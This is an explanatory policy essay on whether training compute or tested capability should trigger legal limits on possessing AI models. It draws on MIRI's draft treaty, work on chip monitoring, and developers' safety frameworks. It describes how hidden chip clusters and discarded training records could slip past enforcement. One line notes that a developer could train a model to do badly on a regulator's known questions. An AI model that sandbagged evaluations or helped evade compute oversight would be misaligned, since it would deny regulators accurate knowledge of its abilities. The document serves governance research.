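# Training compute or tested capability as the trigger for limits on possessing AI models

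## What a trigger for a possession limit has to do

A possession limit on artificial intelligence is a rule about who may hold a powerful AI model, or whether anyone may. States already limit possession of plutonium and live smallpox virus. Every such rule needs a trigger, the property that brings a thing under the rule. The trigger for plutonium is easy to check because a laboratory can analyse a sample. For AI models, people disagree about what to measure. Some would count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Others would test its capabilities, such as whether it can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Several laws and proposals combine the two, and a 2026 proposal would instead measure how well a model predicts text.

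### Holding a model and training one

Someone who possesses a language model has a file. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start out random and take on useful values during training, most of which consists of practice at predicting text. Anyone who has the trained numbers, plus suitable chips and software, can run the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2024). At two bytes each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a two-terabyte laptop drive. The main stage of training took just under two months on 2,048 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work, but copying the weights over a ten-gigabit network link takes about eighteen minutes at full speed. The copy works as well as the original, and making it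 requires no training data or knowledge of how the model was built.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. A ban on training and a limit on possession therefore cover different things. Frontier training is a conspicuous event that needs a data centre and a lot of electricity, while possession is an ongoing state that can begin wherever there is a disk to hold the model. A rule can forbid training without limiting possession. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans large new training runs but lets people keep using older models whose weights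 are already public, on the ground that nobody could stop them.

Possession is also hard to end. A holder ordered to give up a model can delete the file and still be unable to prove it. Barnett gives several reasons. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves numerous snapshots. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace such as a chip's power use that reveals what it is computing. The developer could do this most easily, having the best access. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that never training a dangerous model costs much less than containing one. That is a good argument for training bans, but it offers little help with models that already exist, which are the ones a possession limit has to deal with. The limit's trigger must work on files found on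 a seized server or in a leak, as well as on models that a developer reports.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

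Developers do not always publish the total, but outsiders can often estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a large database of models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token (a word or a piece of one), the model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from its error, it then works backwards through the same network, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

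"Parameters used per token" needs care. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts: 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters take part at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would estimate the training compute at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times too high, and would wrongly place the model above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

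Multiplying chips by time by speed gives a second check on the inputs, and it supports them. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training stage, on H800 chips, an export version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Spread over those hours, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP comes to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or some 35 per cent of the H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. The agreement is only rough, because DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's top speed is about twice as high. Still, nothing in the published figures suggests a tenfold error, which is about the right standard to apply. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that the two methods can differ by a factor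 of two, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

The formula also reproduces an official figure. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the Commission in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the same result.

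The DeepSeek estimate counts only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Including the later stages would add little for this model, because they took under 5 per cent of the reported GPU-hours. The reported hours also exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. No common standard establishes which of these a count should include, so a rule has to specify this in its own definition.

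### History and ability

A car has an odometer. A weights file has none, and much of the dispute over triggers comes back to this.

An inspector who holds the file can work out the first quantity in the formula by counting parameters and looking at how the network routes its tokens, but the file does not contain the second, the number of training tokens. If two models have files of the same size and layout, but one was trained on one trillion tokens and the other on fifteen trillion, their training compute differs fifteenfold, and counting the numbers in the files will not reveal the difference. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing particular data from trained models, makes the related point that the final parameters cannot be used to prove that a given text was never used in training. The evidence of training compute is in the developer's logs, the cloud company's bills and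 the power records, which a thief has no reason to take with the model.

An inspector can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI does this by collecting models whose compute is known, fitting a curve of scores against compute for each of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and reading off the compute that would explain an unknown model's scores. The method works best among models built with similarly efficient methods. Erben and colleagues would use the same relationship to identify models for investigation when they perform unusually well for their declared compute. But using it to apply a compute rule to a file of unknown origin is circular, because the inspector would test the model's abilities to estimate its compute, which the rule uses only as a stand-in for its abilities. The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives its best-documented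 entries an error band of a factor of three in either direction and its most speculative ones a factor of thirty-one. The speculative group includes OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most closely studied models in the world.

Capability is different, because an inspector with the file can load the model and test it. But the result depends on more than the file. The same weights achieve more with a search engine or a program that runs code. They also do better when the user writes good prompts, or asks forty times and keeps the best reply. Further training can improve them again. Pistillo and colleagues report that many such improvements are worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. A claim that a model can do something therefore means that its weights can do it with particular tools and a particular amount of computation.

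A model's test results depend on how it is used, so a capability rule can either fix the test set-up or cover whatever the weights could do in skilled hands. Barnett takes the second approach and counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into a harmful one. Either way, a model that passed last year may fail this year because somebody has found a better way to use it, even though its weights and training compute haven't changed.

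### Covered by the rule, or found by the inspector

Suppose a law requires a licence to hold any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company trains a model with ten times that much, and a criminal group steals the weights. The law plainly covers the stolen copy, because it applies regardless of who paid for the training. But the officials who watch large chip clusters will almost certainly not notice the copy, since the thieves trained nothing and can run the model on a few machines.

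A compute rule drafted like the one above covers stolen models, although it doesn't help detect them. The common complaint that compute rules "don't work" on stolen models confuses coverage with detection. If the law banned only *training* such a model, it would not cover the thieves either.

Capability rules have the same gap between coverage and detection as compute rules. They cover a dangerous model on a hidden server, but nobody can test it until it is found. Under either trigger, finding models depends on informers, security at the developer, intelligence services and the tracking of chips. The triggers differ once an inspector has the file without its records and must decide whether the law applies. Under a capability rule, the inspector can at least try testing the model.

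*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules. It treats locating chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training run, and authenticating a model evaluation as separate problems with separate tools. Authenticating an evaluation includes making sure that the model tested is the one in use, a difficulty specific to capability rules. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor every running copy of a model is to keep its weights from leaving a data centre and monitor that data centre closely. Erben and colleagues similarly distinguish checking a compute figure that a developer has declared from discovering an undeclared run, which is much harder.

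### Five tests for a trigger

Published criteria for a good trigger overlap considerably. Pistillo and colleagues favour a measure that tracks risk, that developers can estimate before training, that outsiders can verify afterwards, that is hard to get round, and that spares small firms and academics. Erben and colleagues have nearly the same list. Both had in mind rules for developers, who keep records and can be located. The list needs some changes for a limit on possession. Cost, for instance, is a poor guide to who should bear the burden when the holder may have paid nothing. Five tests remain: a trigger should be clear in advance, checkable on a model already held, hard to game, stable as technology changes, and seldom wrong.

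A possession offence punishes people for having something, so they need to know in advance what is illegal to have. A developer needs to know whether a model will be legal to keep before paying to train it, and anyone else needs to know before downloading a copy. Developers budget their compute before a training run, but they learn for certain what the model can do only afterwards.

The published lists of criteria mostly omit whether a trigger can be checked on a model someone already holds. Pistillo and colleagues say compute can be verified after training, by which they mean from chip-hours and billing data. Those records are enough when the company cooperates.

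People will game any trigger. A developer can split a training run between cloud providers, argue that some stage of training does not count, or train a model to do badly on the questions that a regulator is known to ask. The easiest way to evade a compute-based possession limit is to discard the training records, unless the law presumes that a model file without records is covered.

A fixed compute threshold can fail to be stable in two ways. First, it covers more models as developers spend more. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Second, better methods reduce the compute that any given ability requires, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

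A trigger can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. Pistillo and colleagues give an example of the first mistake: MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery tool, produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents, once its users told it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. It used far too little compute to reach any threshold set for large language models. The harm from catching a harmless model depends on what the rule then does. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, so a false alarm results in some paperwork and an evaluation. Under a possession limit, somebody loses a model they were using safely. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a possession limit, because once the model has spread, nobody can show that every copy is gone. A measure that is good enough to select models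 for closer scrutiny may therefore not be good enough to decide who may keep one.

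## The case for a training-compute limit

The most detailed proposal for a compute limit is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that artificial superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

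Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they settle for compute because a developer can calculate it before training a model, when nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, adds that a test after training "might be too late", since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Belfield (2024) makes the same argument for national laws in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Regulators often learn what a system can do only after its training or even its release, which Belfield calls untenable when the system could do serious harm or be stolen.

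### The draft's limits

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the facility. The coalition's technical body can then ask for copies of the partially trained model and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

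A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model. Under the draft, this limit covers any new training of a model that predates the agreement, so that nobody can take an old public model and greatly improve it. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a numerical rule has the advantage that prosecutors don't have to prove what the model can do. Scher and colleagues compare the rule to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and so avoided arguments over vaguer wording.

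The count has to allow for number formats. Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. The draft counts both the operations in the format the developer used and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, then uses the higher figure. It doesn't define "equivalent", but its measure of chip capacity scales with the number of bits. On that basis, a 32-bit operation counts as two. An 8-bit operation is equivalent to half a 16-bit operation but still counts as one, because the draft uses the higher figure. If the draft used only the 16-bit equivalent, a developer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training stage of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 4-bit arithmetic, report 0.8 × 10²⁴, and avoid the ban.

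### Tracking capability and cost

MIRI gives four reasons, adapted from Erben and colleagues, for using training compute as the trigger. Developers can measure it before training, it roughly tracks capability, it tracks cost, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips.

MIRI expects compute to track capability more closely under the agreement because it would also restrict research on better algorithms. MIRI accepts that without such restrictions, a model trained with good data and methods can outperform one that used more compute. Researchers also know less about how performance depends on post-training and inference compute than on pretraining compute. A country that adopted only the compute threshold would therefore get a less reliable proxy for capability than MIRI expects under the full agreement.

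The cost argument depends on where the threshold is. Belfield had in mind 10²⁶ FLOP, which only a few companies could reach, perhaps once or twice a year each, so compliance would take up a small part of their budgets. MIRI estimates that a training run at its own, lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. Many start-ups could afford that, so this limit would apply to far more than the largest companies.

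### Checking compute by monitoring chips

A few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those. The draft uses these bottlenecks to track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Each country would also have 120 days to find its existing clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring them into declared facilities.

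Inspectors at those facilities would use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. Another control is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so a cluster with slow cables can run an existing model but can't do much large-scale training.

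Aguirre (2023) hopes to do more of this remotely. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay updated in March 2025, describes chips that report their location and stop working unless an authority renews their permission (in the chapter *How to not build AGI*). The chips could also sign a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute behind a model, so that a weights file would come with a record of how much compute was used to produce it. Aguirre believes that today's chips already contain the hardware for a first version.

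Scher and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that chip owners could get round current security features. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold up against capable states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliance among the tools that do not yet exist at the standard governments need. So for now, the checks require on-site inspectors who know where the chips are.

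Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that as clusters get smaller, enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Ownership records help, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that these records leave roughly a million AI chips unaccounted for.

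The draft's answer to small clusters is that they are too slow to matter. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The arithmetic is

16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 730 days.

According to the notes to the draft, the figure assumes H100s running for two years in 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, or 990 trillion operations per second. That rate equals the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of top speed, the run would take two and a half years in 8-bit arithmetic and five years in 16-bit.

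The calculation is right for one cluster of 16 chips, but somebody willing to break the law can use more chips. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, assuming the same speed per chip and no losses from connecting the chips. It also includes Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy it is to find, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
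| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Hard; fits in a container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Uncertain; ordinary-looking cooling |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |

A container of 100 chips could be used to break MIRI's ban in four months, and the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten review would probably not find it. Eight separate networked clusters of 16 chips would need at least three months to do the same. The draft forbids linking clusters this way, but violations still have to be detected, a problem that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses. Post-training is even easier to conceal, since a single cluster of 16 chips reaches the 10²³ limit in 73 days.

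A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to police, because breaking it within a few months takes about 100,000 chips. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if their owners actively conceal them. MIRI acknowledges that monitoring favours a higher threshold and that its 16-chip line "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but it chose to give this consideration little weight. The ability to monitor chips is therefore a good argument for compute limits in general but a weaker one for the number MIRI picked.

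### Choosing the number

MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. Developers have scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as pretraining compute grows. But someone would still have to work out how those errors correspond to real-world abilities. The formulas also apply only to fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly.

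MIRI based its limit on existing models. The 10²⁴ limit is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), which were near the frontier in 2025. MIRI believed at the time that even the frontier models, trained with far more compute, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It meant the gap to leave room for better methods, but the gap may not last until the treaty begins. MIRI imagines a start one to two years later and cites research that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a 10²⁴ run could produce a model as capable as one that previously needed 9 × 10²⁴, which is more than either of those models used.

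The other numbers were chosen for more practical reasons. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to do one by accident, and models of that size had seemed harmless. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version tied to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, state that the 16-chip limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

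MIRI describes its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that nobody can build a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods that exist when the agreement begins. It defends a low limit by comparing the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. The comparison justifies caution, but it would support a limit of 10²³ just as well as one of 10²⁴. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is roughly right and researchers one day match the brain's efficiency, MIRI's limit would permit a system that learns as much as a person does.

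A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post raised the possibility that 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train a superintelligence. A single H100 could then do the training in little more than a day, and no government could enforce a cap that low. A compute limit works only if dangerous models need more compute than people can hide. Nobody has shown that they do, and MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research are meant to keep the compute needed above that level.

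Other proposals set higher caps, up to a thousand times MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP for the "pause button" plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵. Aguirre also proposes a ban at 10²⁷, with reporting from 10²⁵.

The caps differ partly because the proposals rely on them to different degrees. Aguirre set the cap above the compute used to train any system by then, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and relies on strict liability and safety licensing for risks from systems below it. Keep the Future Human accepts that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that only a quite low cap would be likely to stop AI capable of severe disruption. MIRI's proposal relies almost entirely on the cap and its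 research restrictions.

MIRI kept the same limits for training runs in 2026, both in the conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues and in its *Summary* of May 2026. The draft allows for later changes. The technical body would test new models to see whether the thresholds still made sense, and its director could change them immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

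*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a different sort of compute limit. It would cap the share of compute that AI companies use for research on new capabilities, for example at 15 per cent, and have auditors check how the companies divide their compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The proposal could slow the arrival of stronger models, but it doesn't include a test for whether someone may keep a particular model.

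### Does the timing argument apply to possession?

Timing is a strong argument for basing a training ban on compute, because a government has to decide before the run starts, when there is no model to test. Compute loses most of this advantage under a possession limit, which applies only once the weights exist and an inspector can test them.

Scher and colleagues designed their limits to apply to training. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have, but their own draft would not require anyone to scrap existing models. They also warn that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will need more invasive controls on its use. They think verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody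 is using an existing one for something dangerous.

A compute-based possession limit would also have to count all the compute that went into a model, whereas the draft limits individual training runs. Aguirre's *Appendixes* show one way to do this. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used for the original model and for the extra training, and a distilled model's total includes the compute of the larger model it learned from. The holder would still need records of that compute to calculate the total. Aguirre would ban deploying any model over the cap, as well as training it, so this proposal is closer to a possession limit than MIRI's is.

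Defenders of a compute limit can fairly argue that it applies before testing is finished, when a model can already be stolen. Copying weights can take minutes, while a careful evaluation takes much longer, and finding out later that the model is dangerous won't bring the copies back. Theft is possible even before training ends, because developers save snapshots along the way. Belfield observed in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Keep the Future Human adds that once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it.

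Under a compute rule, a developer can calculate when a training run will cross the threshold and have the guards, access controls and licence in place by then. A pure capability rule leaves the model's status undecided until the evaluation is finished, and those are the weeks when a theft would do the most damage. A legislature could avoid this delay by restricting every new model until it passes a test, but that would restrict huge numbers of small, harmless models unless the law first excluded them by some other measure, such as compute.

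The reply doesn't show that compute should decide who may keep a model permanently. A compute rule makes a stolen copy illegal, but neither it nor a test can retrieve the copy. The risk of theft is a better reason to limit training. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American development would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to steal or distil. Once a reliable test has shown what a model can do, a regulator can learn little more from its training compute about whether it is safe to hold.

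## The case for a capability limit

People want to limit the possession of AI models because of what someone could do with them. A capability limit is based directly on this, so the law covers a set of weights if it can, for example, give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. One test result applies to the original weights and every stolen copy. A distilled model may have taken very little compute of its own, so a compute rule might miss it unless the law also counts the compute of the model it learned from, as Aguirre proposes, and someone can prove which model that was. A capability rule doesn't require that proof, and it still covers a dangerous model if a developer finds a way to train it with much less compute.

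A capability rule also doesn't restrict harmless models, however large they are. MIRI's draft treaty has to let officials make exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, because training compute doesn't distinguish them from other models. Under a capability rule, someone accused of illegal possession can defend themselves by showing that their model can't do what the law is meant to prevent, which would be irrelevant under a compute rule.

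*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, compares compute thresholds with thresholds that work well in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine. Doctors have good evidence linking birth weight to risk, but Cohere argues that the link between compute and risk is much weaker. One of its examples is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. These parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used only 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon still took about five times as much compute, so a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover Falcon but not the more capable Llama model.

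### From a harm to a score

Many AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes the thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. The companies wrote them to decide how to guard their own models, but a legislature drafting a possession limit would have to take similar steps. OpenAI has published enough detail to follow its process from beginning to end.

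OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with severe harms, which it defines as those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI closely tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such a harm, if tests can measure it, and if people couldn't have caused the harm in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that meet these criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it didn't meet them.

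The next step is to identify the ability that would make the harm possible. Google DeepMind does this in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of abilities it would need. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out all the engineering for a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds, and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training.

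"Help" has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if regulators compared each model with whatever people already had, every new model might add only a little, and novices could eventually become able to make weapons without any single model crossing the threshold.

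Nobody can responsibly test the ability by asking novices to build weapons, so OpenAI uses substitutes. It believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed. It therefore tests whether a model can supply that skill, and compares its scores with those of human experts. For one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI set the cut-off at 31 per cent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results for the High threshold:

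| Test | Task | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose all the true statements about a laboratory problem | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | Correct errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that usually require hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

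OpenAI counts this as three passes out of four and treats Astra as High. Only two of the passes are clear, because Astra refused many of the tacit-knowledge questions. Its score on that test could have been anywhere from 63 to 90 per cent, and the cut-off lies within that range.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff considers test scores along with other evidence and advises the company's leadership. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to give early warning that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. If a model sets off the alert but turns out to be far from that level, the company may adjust the alert threshold. This kind of judgement is reasonable inside a company, but it doesn't help someone work out whether they may legally download a model. To address this, a possession law could include a list of models that have crossed the law's capability threshold, much as drug laws list controlled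 substances. Someone would still have to decide whether a listing covered modified versions of the model.

Finally, a capability limit must specify what happens when a model crosses the threshold. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls and, for biology, safeguards against misuse before release. At its Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, and says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. A possession limit would need its own requirements, such as a licence, secure storage or a duty to give up the model.

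### What Anthropic changed

A company can change the consequences of a voluntary threshold whenever it likes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original September 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates its own plans from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

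Anthropic kept some conditional commitments for models capable of automating AI research. It will delay such a model as needed if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

The change weakens the voluntary system, but it's also an argument for a law. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. A national law would at least remove the problem of competition between companies in the same country.

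Anthropic's revisions also show how hard it is to write a threshold that lasts. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an argument that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, partly because fixed tests could miss new risks. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. A company can revise such wording when problems come up. The same wording would be much harder to use in a criminal law, especially because most holders of a model have no research staff to compare the model with.

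### "Not ruled out" and "shown"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic explained that, unlike with previous models, it could not clearly rule out that the model could give substantial help to people with basic training who wanted to make weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The new measures included filters for weapons-related requests and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, which make such a large file harder to steal.

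OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI applied the safeguards for High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2026, it also treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

In these cases the developer had no good evidence either way about whether the model had the ability. This is common because written tests are better at ruling out an ability than at showing it. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that answers every question correctly might still be little use to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory. As models improve and pass the tests, developers can no longer use the results to rule out danger, but they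 still have no proof of it. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table because models may have become too good at them for the results to be informative.

Uplift studies, which compare how well people do laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, can provide better evidence. OpenAI says further such studies might change its conclusion about Astra. But they have to use harmless tasks, so they can't fully show that a model would help someone make a weapon.

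Tests can be much more realistic in cybersecurity, because testers can attack software on their own machines. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

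Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold, which OpenAI had previously been unable to rule out. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench, but that was weak evidence because the model might have learned about the flaws in training. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

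Acting before there is proof takes a company time and money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models it monitors. Someone could go to prison for breaking a possession limit, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence. But it would be reckless to wait for proof when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

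The law should probably require different levels of evidence for different restrictions. If testers can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, the law could delay its publication and require secure storage. It could ban possession only once testers had shown that the model has the ability. For biological weapons, the legislature would have to specify what indirect evidence is enough, since a direct demonstration would be unacceptable.

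### Testing the weights without their safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. An inspector who tested Fable through an ordinary account could conclude that it was much less dangerous than Mythos, but someone who held the weights could run the model without Fable's safeguards. A possession limit should treat the two as one model and judge it by what it can do without those safeguards.

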